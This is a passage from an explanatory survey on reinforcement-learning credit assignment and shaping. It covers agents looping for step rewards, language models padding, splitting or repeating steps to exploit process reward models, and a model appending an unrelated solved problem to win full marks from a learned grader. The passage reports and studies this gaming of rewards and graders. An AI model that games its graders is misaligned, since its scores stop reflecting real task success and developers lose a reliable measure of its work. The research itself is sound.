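Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorised test questions cannot be the whole explanation. They also found that the same random rewards had different effects depending on what the model had already learned. They took two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pre-training and one from slightly later, and trained both on the same answers with the same rewards. On answers written by the earlier version, the earlier model gained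 an average of 0.6 points and the later one 4.5. On answers written by the later version, the earlier model gained 2.9 points and the later one 13.7.

The gains were also unstable. Across twelve checkpoints from the later stage of training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the average gain exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints. Some single runs did far better, and one rose from 13.5% to 80%. But choosing the best run requires knowing the correct answers, so the averages better show the effect of random rewards.

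### Stronger habits and new skills

Training can make an existing behaviour more frequent, and it can teach the model to do something it could not do before. Normal training mixes these two effects, and the random-reward experiments separate them. Mao and colleagues proved that random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so any improvement has to build on what the model and its prompts already supply.

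Random rewards seem mostly to have amplified the model's existing habit of using Python. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 60.9% of its answers right when it used code and 28.0% when it did not. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin each answer by proposing to use Python, its accuracy rose by 15 points, about 70% of the gain from random rewards. When they rewarded correct answers, the use of code first rose sharply and then fell as the model got better at solving problems without it. Under random rewards, the use of code did not fall in this way.

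Amplifying a habit does not always help. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, wrote code in 92.2% of its answers, but it got only 39.9% of those answers right, compared with 61.5% of its answers without code. Rewarding correct answers made it use less code. GRPO could correct this habit because answers with code failed more often, so on average it penalised writing code. It does not penalise a useless habit in this way if the habit never causes a failure.

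The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training with spurious rewards as a routine control. Such a run resembles the yoked controls in the experiments on rats. If a habit grows as much under random rewards as under real ones, its growth under real rewards is not evidence that it helped the model earn them. A single run is not enough, because a habit can also grow by chance.

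## When does an agent collect step rewards instead of finishing the task?

An agent may also repeat a useless step because the designer rewards it, as happened with the skaters that rode the arena walls and stopped playing. Such a reward does not average out with more experience.

In one of the earliest reports, from 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. To help it learn, they also rewarded it for riding toward the goal. At first they did not penalize it for riding away, and the agent rode in circles around its starting point, earning reward on the part of each circle that led toward the goal and losing none on the rest.

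The key-door task could have the same flaw. Suppose an agent receives a bonus of 0.01 for each square it moves closer to the door and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. If moving away carries no penalty, an agent that steps back and forth for 300 steps collects the bonus 150 times, for a total of 1.5, which is more than the reward for reaching the goal. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from a boat-racing game that also rewarded collecting items. The agent circled a small area and picked up the same items repeatedly instead of completing the race. Unlike the pigs, which earned less food because they rooted their coins, this agent circled because doing so earned it reward.

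Small rewards can also mislead an agent when finishing the task would earn more. In *Superstition in the Network*, the 2019 paper that includes the banker game, Philip Bontrager and colleagues ran a standard deep RL algorithm on games with deliberately misleading rewards, and several of the games reliably deceived it. One game has two paths to the exit, and a wall closes behind the agent once it chooses. One path has a few coins near the start, while the other has more coins in total but further along. An agent that finds the near coins early in training may soon take that path almost every time, so it rarely learns how much reward the other path offers.

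The two failures need different fixes. The bicycle agent found a good policy for a badly written reward, so the designer has to change the reward. An agent that settles for the near coins has not found the best policy for its reward, so it needs to explore more.

### What a loop is worth

Suppose an agent stands at a waypoint that pays 1 on every visit, including this one. It can step off and back on, which earns another 1 every two steps. Or it can walk on to the goal, which is five steps away, pays 10 and ends the attempt. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two plans are worth

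looping forever: 1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9025) ≈ 10.3

finishing: 1 + 10 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 8.7

An agent that learns this task perfectly will therefore never finish it. It can collect the reward of 1 any number of times, which the designer may have overlooked when setting the goal's reward at 10. The reward for reaching the goal would have to be about 12 for finishing to be the better plan.

Whether the agent loops or finishes also depends on the discount factor. At 0.9, looping is worth 5.3 and finishing 6.9, so the agent finishes. At 0.99, looping is worth 50.3 and finishing 10.5, so it loops. Designers often raise the discount factor to make a distant goal count for more, but this raises the value of the loop even more.

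A time limit would not remove the loops either. Once the agent has collected the waypoint reward, walking straight to the goal is worth 7.74. Doing another lap first is worth 0.9025 × (1 + 7.74), or 7.89. Each extra lap gains 0.15, so the best plan is to keep looping until the agent has just enough time left to reach the goal. This agent would reach the goal on every attempt, so a designer who checked only the success rate would not notice the laps.

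Rewarding the agent only the first time it reaches the waypoint would solve the problem here. Mazes in which an agent cannot put a key back down work this way, because it can be rewarded only once for picking up each key. This is harder to arrange when the reward is for gradual progress, as it was for the bicycle, because the agent can make and undo progress in many small amounts.

### A bonus that cancels around a loop

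Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a general solution in 1999, known as potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which says roughly how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

added reward = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Moving to a more promising state usually earns a bonus, and moving back costs at least as much. To see why this removes the incentive to loop, add up the discounted bonuses over an attempt that passes through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on until *s*_T:

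[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel (a telescoping sum). If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains, which the agent cannot change because it depends only on the starting state.

In the waypoint example, suppose the designer removes the reward of 1 and instead gives the waypoint a potential of 4 and the square beside it a potential of 3. The squares on the way to the goal have potentials of 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the goal has a potential of 0 because the attempt ends there. With a discount factor of 0.95, the added rewards are as follows.

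| Move | Potential before and after | Added reward |
|---|---|---|
| Step off the waypoint | 4 to 3 | −1.15 |
| Step back on | 3 to 4 | 0.80 |
| First step toward the goal | 4 to 5 | 0.75 |
| Second step | 5 to 6 | 0.70 |
| Third step | 6 to 7 | 0.65 |
| Fourth step | 7 to 8 | 0.60 |
| Reach the goal | 8 to 0 | −8.00 |

Each lap now brings a penalty of 1.15 and, a step later, a reward of 0.80, for a discounted loss of 0.39. Over endless laps, the discounted losses add up to 4. The added rewards on the way to the goal also come to −4 once discounted, because the large deduction at the end outweighs the four bonuses. The additions therefore lower the return of both plans by the same amount, and the agent still gains 7.74 from the goal itself by finishing.

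The theorem holds only if the potential depends on the state alone, so a designer who wants to reward a first visit has to make the visit part of the state. The formula must also use the agent's own discount factor, γ. If the designer leaves out γ and rewards the change in potential, an agent that starts on the square beside the waypoint gains 1 by stepping onto it and loses 0.95, after discounting, by stepping off, for a net gain of 0.05 on each lap.

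The potential must also be zero wherever an attempt can end. Suppose a crash also ends the attempt, but the designer gives an agent that crashes on the last square before the goal a potential of 8. After four steps, the agent can crash there and keep 0.95⁴ × 8, or 6.5, in shaping reward that a final potential of zero would have cancelled. With a goal reward of 10, reaching the goal is still better, at 7.7. With a goal reward of 8, it would be worth only 6.2, and the best policy would be to crash. In a task that never ends, the last term shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1.

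Under these conditions, any policy that is best with the added rewards is also best without them. Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus without this form changes the best policy in at least one task. A fixed reward for reaching a waypoint may still be harmless in a particular task, as it was above with a discount factor of 0.9, but the designer has to check.

The guarantee covers only which policy is best, not how quickly an agent will find it or whether it will find it at all, so a poorly chosen potential can still mislead an agent during training. And if the original reward favours the wrong behaviour, the shaped reward will too.

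### Padding an answer with easy steps

A language model can collect step rewards by writing more sentences if developers train it with a process reward model, a second model that scores each intermediate step. Good scores are expensive to obtain. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) note in *ScalePRM* that the most widely used set of human judgments needed 800,000 labels to cover just 12,000 problems. Many developers therefore use automatically generated labels. Whether the labels are human or automatic, the scores are estimates, and a model in training may find steps that score well without helping to solve the problem.

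In an early case from 2024, Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues found that a language model could earn high rewards from some process reward models by repeating correct but unnecessary steps. Training on these rewards could produce a worse model than rewarding correct answers alone. One of their remedies was to reward each step by the difference between neighbouring scores, so that intermediate scores cancel when the rewards are summed, much as potentials do in potential-based shaping.

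Cheng and colleagues (2025) traced the problem to the usual practice of adding up rewards. According to a summary by Yang and colleagues, Cheng's team substantially reduced the exploitation by replacing the sum of future step rewards with the minimum. Some invented scores between 0 and 1 show why.

| Answer | Sum of scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Three working steps scoring 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
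| The same three, plus ten trivial steps scoring 0.99 | 12.2 | 0.6 |
| One trivial step scoring 0.99 and nothing else | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The ten trivial steps earn more than four times as much reward as the actual solution under the sum, but nothing under the minimum, because a chain then gets only the reward of its worst step. The last row shows that a model can still keep its worst score high by leaving out the hard steps, so using the minimum also requires checking that the model actually answered the question.

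Some evidence suggests that this check matters in practice. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) report that Cheng and colleagues found their method prone to exploitation when they did not also reward correct final answers. In Zhang and colleagues' own comparison, Cheng and colleagues' method averaged 42.2% across six mathematics benchmarks without such rewards and 46.7% with them. An ordinary process reward model averaged 36.9% without them. The comparison is between complete training methods, so the minimum may not account for the whole difference.

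### Measuring the repetition

Zhang and colleagues also measured how repetitive a model becomes when it exploits step rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 57,000 mathematics problems without checking its final answers. Their program treated every blank line as the start of a new step, so the model could create more steps just by adding blank lines. The credit for a piece of text included all the step rewards that came after it.

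Their repetition score counts how many short word sequences occur more than once. For sequences of *n* words it is

repetition = 1 − (number of different sequences ÷ total number of sequences)

The repetition score was the fraction of word sequences that repeated an earlier one. It was calculated separately for sequences of two and three words, and the higher value was used. "The dog ran the dog ran" contains five two-word sequences, two of which are repeats, giving 0.4. It contains four three-word sequences, one of which is a repeat, giving 0.25. Its score is therefore 0.4.

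They tested two existing kinds of process reward model, one that judges each step on its own and one trained to rank the steps of an answer against each other. With both, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell. The answers became very long, and their repetition scores came close to the maximum of 1. In one example, the model set up an arithmetic sequence problem sensibly, then repeated the heading "Sum of the first 9 terms" many times, and finally produced only fragments of words.

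The alternative they propose, conditional reward modelling, makes padding unprofitable. Their reward model estimates *h*, the probability that a step is where the reasoning first goes wrong, given that every earlier step was sound. The reward for the step is

reward = log(1 − *h*)

Because 1 − *h* is a probability, its logarithm is never above zero, so no step can earn a positive reward. If three steps have error probabilities of 10%, 40% and 20%, their rewards add up to −0.84. Ten more steps with an error probability of 1% each would lower the total to −0.94, whereas summing 1 − *h* without the logarithm would raise the total from 2.3 to 12.2.

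A reward that is never positive creates the opposite incentive, because a model can avoid penalties by writing less. Zhang and colleagues found that answers became much shorter when they used the logarithm of the two ordinary models' scores as the reward. Their own reward model should discourage this because they train it on whether the whole answer was correct, so an answer that stops before solving the problem should count as wrong. But avoiding penalties doesn't fully explain the shortening, because answers also became much shorter when they used 1 − *h* itself as the reward, which is positive and should encourage more steps.

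With conditional rewards, the model's repetition stayed low and its accuracy kept improving. It averaged 48.5% across the six benchmarks, compared with 43.7% for a model rewarded only for correct final answers. Some of these benchmarks are small, so individual scores can vary a lot by chance.

Zhang and colleagues derive their reward from potential-based shaping, where the potential is the logarithm of the probability that the reasoning is still sound. Because this potential is not zero at the end of the answer, the step rewards do not cancel. They add up to the logarithm of the reward model's estimate that the whole answer is right. The method can therefore work without anyone checking the answers, but the 1999 guarantee does not cover it, so a model could still learn to write answers that the reward model overrates.

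### Splitting steps and merging them

An average may seem safer than a sum, since adding steps does not automatically increase it. Rahman and colleagues tried this with a process reward model that judges each step correct or incorrect and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. In one of their experiments the reward was

reward = 0.4 × (correct steps ÷ all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

where the verdict is 1 or 0. Suppose a solution has three correct steps and one wrong one, so that 0.75 of its steps are correct. If the model splits the three correct steps into twelve, the share rises to 12 out of 13, or 0.92. The mistake is still there and the verdict has not changed, but the reward has gone up by 0.07.

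GRPO can strongly reinforce splitting even when the difference in reward is this small. Suppose the model makes four attempts that all fail, and in two of them it splits its correct steps. Those two get a reward of 0.37 and the others get 0.30. GRPO gives the split attempts an advantage of +1 and the others −1, the same as in a group with two right answers and two wrong ones. If only correct answers were rewarded, four failures would produce no update.

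The model learned to split its steps. One problem asks for every number base above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The model solved it in 19 steps after 80 training updates, but after 270 updates it took 39 steps to reach the same answer, some of which only made remarks such as that a notation represents a number. Splitting doesn't raise the reward if the grader finds no errors, because the share of steps graded correct is already 1. But the model writes its solution before it is graded, so adding safe steps still raises its expected reward. This version of the reward produced the lowest accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared.

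A different reward, which gave each step +1 or −1 divided by the number of steps, had the opposite effect. The model learned to put its entire solution into a single step. A correct one-step solution earns 1 and a correct ten-step solution earns 0.1 per step, so their totals are equal. But the method then subtracts the average reward of all steps in all attempts from each step's reward. With one attempt of each kind, that average is 2/11, or about 0.18, which leaves the single step with 0.82 and the ten steps with a total of −0.82. Rahman and colleagues add that the grader still tried to divide the single block into parts, but it usually marked the first part as correct, so the model kept its reward.

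The third method was meant to keep mistakes in successful solutions from earning credit. It set the advantage to zero for wrong steps in successful solutions and for correct steps in failed ones. Without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions grew longer throughout training. The grader had trouble with long solutions and marked few of their steps as wrong, so the method had little to correct.

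A learned grader can fail even when the reward depends only on its overall verdict. Rahman and colleagues at first did not restrict the form of an answer, and the model learned to attempt the problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve. In one case it answered 2.5 to a question about a walk, where the correct answer was 204, then multiplied a matrix by −½, and the grader gave it full marks. Training rewards reached their maximum while accuracy on the benchmarks fell to nearly zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by requiring exactly one final answer with nothing after it.

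### Saying the same criticism twice

Padding also earns rewards outside mathematics. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two responses, criticise them and choose the better one. The models earned a reward for the right choice and a bonus when their criticisms resembled a human reviewer's.

Their first measure of resemblance was recall, the proportion of the human's criticisms that the model also made. Extra criticisms can never lower recall, and the model learned to produce far too many. They then used F1, which combines recall with precision, the proportion of the model's criticisms that match the human's. This worked until later in training, when the model began to repeat identical criticisms. Its answers became excessively long, and the bonus kept rising while the reward for correct choices fell.

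Repeating a criticism could raise F1, just as splitting steps raised the share of correct ones. Suppose the human made two criticisms and the model makes three, only one of which matches. Its recall is 1/2, its precision is 1/3 and its F1 is 0.4. If it states the matching criticism three times and the grader counts every copy, precision rises to 3/5 and F1 to 0.55. Wang and colleagues paid the bonus when F1 exceeded 0.5, so repetition would earn it in this example. They don't report how often the model repeated itself or exactly how the grader counted copies. In response to the problem, they instructed the grader to check for repeated arguments first.

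The bonus went only to models that had made the right choice, but this condition alone did not prevent the padding, because a model that had chosen correctly could still earn more by repeating itself.

### Where step rewards help

The simplest way to avoid these problems would be to reward only the final result. Yang and colleagues point out that such rewards are harder to exploit because a model has fewer things to manipulate. But they also provide little guidance in a long task, and a model can earn them by reaching the right answer for the wrong reasons.

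When there are only two possible answers, models often choose the correct one for the wrong reasons. Wang and colleagues estimate that 20% to 30% of the correct choices made by leading models came with flawed criticisms. Rewarding the choice alone would strengthen those criticisms too. Despite the later repetition, models that also earned the bonus for good criticisms chose more accurately than models trained on the choice alone. The advantage appeared after about 70 training updates and lasted for the rest of the main comparison.

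Rahman and colleagues also got good results from a grader that checks steps. The grader wrote an assessment of each step before giving a verdict, and only the verdict counted as reward. The trained model averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when answers were rewarded for matching the known solution. The written assessments seem to have helped, because on three of the benchmarks a grader that produced them led to 41.1% accuracy, while one that gave only a verdict led to 33.5%. Random rewards brought no improvement, so this was not the effect Shao and colleagues found. Checking the steps can therefore improve a reward even if the steps are not rewarded separately.

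Step rewards can also teach a model to do something it almost never does by itself. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single competition problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers satisfy an equation. Before training, the model solved it in 3.9% of attempts. Rewarding only the correct answer raised this only to 10.2%, because the model rarely produced a complete solution for the training to strengthen. Clay and colleagues then identified five milestones on the way to the answer and gave a larger reward for each later one. This raised the success rate to 92.2%.

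This is the most favourable case for step rewards. Clay and colleagues could define the milestones accurately because they had only one problem, and they tested the model on that same problem. Larger rewards for later milestones also made those harder steps worth reaching, and repeating an early milestone would not have counted as reaching a new one.

Even so, a model could earn more reward without solving the problem. Before starting RL, Clay and colleagues trained another copy of the model to avoid the correct answer. With milestone rewards, this copy learned some of the intermediate steps and its average reward climbed to about 0.6, but it never solved the problem in 128 attempts.

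Clay and colleagues found a milder version of this in a simpler task, where a model had to produce an exact film quotation. A small model that started with a success rate of about 0.5% reached nearly 50% when it was rewarded for getting close to the wording, compared with 10% when only the exact quotation counted. But for a copy that could already reproduce the quotation well, the reward for closeness gave worse results than the strict one. They suggest that it rewarded near misses too much.

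In robotics, Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, avoid writing milestones by hand. They compare an agent's past successes and failures, and add a reward to each step according to which of the two it resembles:

added reward = λ × log(*w*⁺ ÷ *w*⁻)

Here *w*⁺ is how often the agent was in this state and took this action at this point in its successful attempts, *w*⁻ is the same frequency for failed attempts, and λ sets the size of the reward. If a move occurred in 30% of successes and 10% of failures, the logarithm is 1.1, and swapping those figures makes it −1.1. A fixed limit keeps very large values from dominating the task's own reward.

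Tsao and colleagues proved that in a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, any policy that maximises this combined reward also maximises success. The reward also depends on timing. If an agent stays in a useful position past the time when it had left that position in every successful attempt, *w*⁺ is then zero and the agent gets the largest penalty. This removes the incentive to wait there, which a fixed bonus for the position would create.

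The experiments by Tsao and colleagues depart from the theorem in one respect. Robots encounter too many states to count, so they trained a classifier to tell successes from failures, and used the same classifier for all points in an attempt. When they fine-tuned π₀, a large model for controlling robots, on four simulated tasks, it still reached 90% success in about half as many steps as with a reward for success alone. They also trained a real robot arm to move an object into a pot, open a drawer and cover a knife with a cloth. The arm succeeded more than 80% of the time on each task, whereas a reward for success alone had produced no improvement on the first two.

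## What do subtask hierarchies and backward training add?

A designer can divide a long task into subtasks and have the agent learn each one as a separate skill, instead of rewarding single steps. The designer can also start the agent close to the goal and move its starting point back as it improves, as in backward chaining with animals. Both methods bring actions closer to the reward that reinforces them, so fewer unrelated actions share the credit. But they also create transitions between skills or between stages of training, where the agent can pick up unneeded behaviour.

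### Skills with their own goals

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, call a reusable sub-policy an option. An option has three parts: the states in which the agent can start it, a policy for choosing actions while it runs, and a condition for stopping. For example, an agent could start a door-opening option wherever there is a door. It would then reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option would end once the door was open. A higher-level policy chooses among options much as an ordinary policy chooses among actions.

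To train an option, the designer gives a value to each state in which the option can end. In a simulated grid of four rooms, Sutton and colleagues gave a value of 1 to the hallway an option was meant to reach and 0 to any other way out of the room. The option's return is the reward the agent collects while the option runs plus the value of the state where it stops, both discounted. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) likewise trains each option on its own reward until the option ends. An action inside an option therefore gets no credit for a lucky event after the option ends, but it also gets no blame for trouble it causes after that point unless the designer accounted for the trouble in the end-state values.

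A simulation by Sutton and colleagues shows how this can slow an agent down. A sliding mass starts at position 0 and has to come to rest at position 2 as quickly as possible. One option brings it to rest at position 1, although the task doesn't require a stop there. Another takes it from anywhere beyond 0.5 to rest at position 2. An agent that always completes its options has to brake almost to a standstill halfway and then speed up again, so the trip takes more than 200 steps. An agent that can switch to the second option early needs only 121.

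Their remedy is to check at every step whether choosing a new option is worth more than continuing the current one, and to switch if it is. They proved that this never makes the overall policy worse if the values are correct. In a second simulation, an agent travelled across open ground from landmark to landmark. It took 600 steps when it went all the way to each landmark and 474 when it could switch early. The best possible route took 425, so early switching removed most of the extra steps.

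### The nearest door

A skill can also end in the wrong place for the rest of the task. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) distinguishes two standards for a policy made up of subtasks. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the most total reward of any policy that the hierarchy allows. A policy is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask's own reward, given the policies of the subtasks below it. A recursively optimal policy can still do badly on the whole task.

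Dietterich's example is a robot that has to leave a room with two doors and reach a goal in the next room, losing 1 point for each move. A subtask called Exit ends when the robot goes through either door. Suppose the near door is two steps away and leaves nine more steps to the goal, while the far door is four steps away and leaves three.

| | Near door | Far door |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to the door | 2 | 4 |
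| Steps from the door to the goal | 9 | 3 |
| Total steps | 11 | 7 |
| Return for Exit if both doors have a value of 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Return for Exit if the doors have values of −9 and −3 | −11 | −7 |

If both doors have the same value, the Exit skill learns to use the near one, and the robot takes 11 steps instead of 7. More training won't change this, because the near door is the best choice under the reward that trains Exit. Potential-based shaping inside the subtask would not help either, since it preserves the subtask's optimal policy.

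The last row of the table shows Dietterich's solution. If the value of each door reflects the total reward for the rest of the journey, the best policy for Exit is also the best for the whole task. But the designer has to know those totals in advance. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin (1995) that begins with guesses, learns the subtasks, corrects the guesses and repeats. It reaches a hierarchically optimal policy, but the repeated learning may take longer than learning the task without subtasks.

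Another solution is to make a separate option for each door, as Sutton and colleagues did for the hallways in their grid. The higher-level policy, which learns from the reward for the whole task, can then compare 2 + 9 with 4 + 3. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) avoids the problem by using subgoals only to add potential-based rewards to the reward for the whole task.

Designers may still prefer the recursive standard because an agent can learn a skill without knowing where it will be used, then reuse it in many tasks. For example, an Exit skill that always takes the nearest door is easy to reuse, but that door will sometimes be the wrong one for the larger task.

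A badly chosen stopping condition can even keep the robot from ever reaching the goal. Suppose the robot can also move back to the first room, and the subtask for the second room counts as complete when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most positions a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back through it. Exit then sends it into the second room again, and it loops forever. Dietterich found such mistakes easy to make in practice. But both maze examples are derivations, so they show what perfect learners would do in these mazes, not how often real hierarchies have this problem.

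### Skills built back from the goal

An agent can find its own subtasks instead of having a designer choose them. In *Skill Discovery in Continuous Reinforcement Learning Domains using Skill Chaining*, Konidaris and Barto (2009) had an agent build a chain of skills backward from the goal. The agent first learns an option that reaches the goal, and a classifier learns which states this option succeeds from. Those states become the target of a second option, whose own starting states become the target of a third, and so on until the chain reaches the agent's starting state.

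In tests of skill chaining, an agent steered a ball past obstacles into a hole in a simulated game. Each action lost the agent 1 or 5 points, and reaching the hole earned 10,000. On average over 100 runs, agents with skill chaining performed clearly better after 50 attempts than agents without skills, and by 250 they had found consistently good solutions. Agents that started with a finished set of skills did well almost immediately, so the skills themselves account for the improvement.

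The nearest-door problem could return at each join in such a chain. While learning a skill, the agent gets a completion bonus for entering the next skill's starting region, and the bonus is the same wherever it enters. Penalties for actions therefore favour the entry point with the smallest total penalty, even if the next skill then has further to go. But the agent has some protection because it chooses when to use each skill according to the reward for the whole game, and it can use single actions instead. In one run that Konidaris and Barto illustrate, the agent skipped a skill it had learned for the start of the route. They report that agents sometimes did this because the skill's policy was poor.

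### Starting close to the answer

An agent can also train backward without dividing its policy into skills. It begins training next to the goal, where even poor attempts often succeed, and then moves to starting positions further and further away. The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) traces the idea to early work by Asada and colleagues, who called it learning from easy missions.

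In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, Florensa and colleagues (2017) automated the choice of starting positions. Their program takes short random walks from the current starting positions to find new ones nearby. It then continues from those where the agent's average return is neither very low nor very high, so that the agent still has something to learn. Salimans and Chen (2018) instead moved the starting point backward along a demonstration.

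Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, applied this approach to language models. They cut a correct written solution at five or six points. In the first stage, the model gets nearly the whole solution and must finish it. In later stages it gets less, until it has only the question. The reward depends only on the final answer, but in the early stages the model writes so little that the reward gives fairly precise information about each step. *IRIS* (2026) uses similar stages for mathematical reasoning in several languages.

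The ending gets the most practice, as in backward chaining with animals, so a useless remark just before the answer could be reinforced from the first stage onward. Unneeded steps could also come from the demonstrations, because Xi and colleagues trained the model to imitate written solutions before starting RL. Both risks are inferences from the procedure, since the experiments measured only whether answers were correct.

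Researchers disagree about whether training from partial solutions can give a model new abilities. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which models trained this way found no answers that they couldn't already reach before RL. The 2025 paper did find new abilities with its own method, which adjusts how much of the solution to reveal for each problem.

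### Where the stages meet

When Xi and colleagues trained a model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its accuracy dropped sharply but temporarily each time they moved the starting point back to begin a new stage. They suggest that the model had adapted too closely to the short, easy continuations of the earlier stage. Mixing all the starting points throughout training removed the drops. Across eight reasoning tasks, the mixed version beat ordinary RL by an average of 4.1 points, while the staged version beat it only slightly.

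A model can also become good at finishing solutions that it would rarely begin by itself. The derivation in *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) starts from a simple identity:

chance of the whole solution = chance of the opening × chance of the rest, given the opening

Suppose a model writes a certain opening in 5% of attempts and then finishes correctly in 80% of those. It produces a correct solution with this opening in 4% of attempts. Training only the continuation could raise this to at most 5%, so the method in that paper also trains the model on the opening. But if the opening contains an unneeded step, the model learns that too.

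A third difficulty is that starting points taken from a good demonstration rarely include the situations an agent gets into through its own mistakes. In *Depth Before Breadth*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) address this by training a language-model agent in two phases. The agent first practises from starting points that move backward along successful demonstrations. Once it can complete most tasks from the beginning, it practises from states it has reached itself.

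They also calculate separate advantages for the moves before and after each join. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the opening moves. Three lead to a state from which it completes the task 75% of the time, and the fourth leads to a state from which it succeeds 25% of the time. The average is 62.5%, so the first three openings get an advantage of +0.125 and the fourth gets −0.375. An opening's advantage therefore depends less on whether one attempt happened to end well. The agent's later moves are compared only with other continuations from the same state.

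A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained with this method completed 90.1% of tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, compared with 72.8% when trained with GRPO. But assigning credit for success more precisely does not remove a detour that never causes a failure, such as a pointless trip to the fridge.

*Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) extends a backward curriculum with practice at recovering from errors. The model learns to output a backtrack command when a line of reasoning breaks the rules of a puzzle, and then to continue from the last valid point with a short record of what failed. The training target is the recovery and not the mistake before it, whereas a dog that jumps and then sits gets a treat for the whole sequence.

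### Keys that open nothing

The agents that hoarded keys in Keys and Chests behaved as if collecting keys were a subtask, although nobody had defined it as one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that they went out of their way to pick up every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally an agent tried to collect the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen, and kept trying until the attempt ended, leaving chests unopened.

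The paper describes this behaviour in words and shows that the average reward was much lower in mazes with many keys, but it does not count the surplus keys. It suggests that the agent learned to pursue keys because they appeared more often than rewards and because, during training, collecting keys went together with opening chests. The penalty for a detour was also small, since at the training discount factor of 0.999, reaching the last chest 50 steps late reduces its value by only about 5%.

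A related experiment in the same paper is a reason to be cautious about saying that the keys had become valuable to the agent, as the light did to the rat. It used CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always beside the wall at the end of the level. The agent's value function gave its highest values near that wall, whether or not a coin was there. If the agent was seeking high value, it should have stayed beside the wall when the researchers made it passable, but it went through and kept moving right in all 114 cases. The policy had learned a different habit from the one that the value function would suggest.

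*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* measured how much contrary experience an agent needs to avoid learning the wrong behaviour. In a rebuilt version of Keys and Chests, standard training led to the wrong behaviour until about 10% of the training mazes had more keys than chests. In the earlier CoinRun experiments, moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to greatly improve the agent's behaviour.

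A derivation in the same paper shows why rare counterexamples may not be enough. Suppose 2% of training mazes have too many keys, and an agent that hoards them loses 0.4 of the possible reward in those mazes. Its average loss over all mazes is 0.008, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can still produce an agent that hoards keys.

The researchers also tried choosing mazes in which the agent fell furthest short of the best possible return. When they calculated that return exactly, their most flexible method worked well even if only one maze in 100,000 originally had surplus keys. In practice, a designer usually has to estimate it from the highest return the agent has achieved so far. With this estimate, the same method did worse than standard training. Agents seldom did well by chance in mazes with few chests, so the estimate understated their shortfall there.

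### Counting unneeded tool calls

Unneeded steps are easier to count in language-model agents, because each tool call, such as a search or file reading, leaves a record. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 221 attempts by two Qwen3.5 models at GAIA, a set of long tasks that require several tools. They used another model to judge which calls an agent could have dropped or merged without losing the evidence for its answer. By this measure, 82.8% of attempts contained at least one removable call, and 68.0% of all calls were removable.

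The most common and least harmful removable calls were those that added no useful information, such as aimless searches and repeated checks of a confirmed result. Calls that closely repeated an earlier one were more strongly associated with wrong answers, partly because some agents kept repeating themselves until they ran out of calls.

These figures probably overstate how often the agents behaved unreasonably, because a search that finds nothing looks removable afterwards even if it was sensible at the time. *LAMB* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which an action is redundant only if it reveals nothing new, changes nothing relevant and prepares no later step. It also assesses each action using only what the agent could have known beforehand, so exploring an unchecked place does not count as redundant just because a shorter route existed.

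Ye and colleagues blame training that rewards correct answers without penalising calls. The share of attempts with removable calls was similar for the smaller model (85.7%) and the larger one (80.2%), which they take as a sign that lack of ability is not the main cause. The comparison did not vary the training, so their explanation is an inference. They then trained models with a reward that penalised calls. One matched its original success rate on GAIA with 58.6% fewer calls, so many of its original calls were dispensable. But on four other sets of questions, the 9-billion-parameter model made fewer calls and succeeded less often.

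*Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It tracked a small Qwen3 agent during GRPO training and found that the agent's tool calls increased steadily. The paper describes the increase as redundant, although some of the extra calls could have helped the agent answer harder questions.

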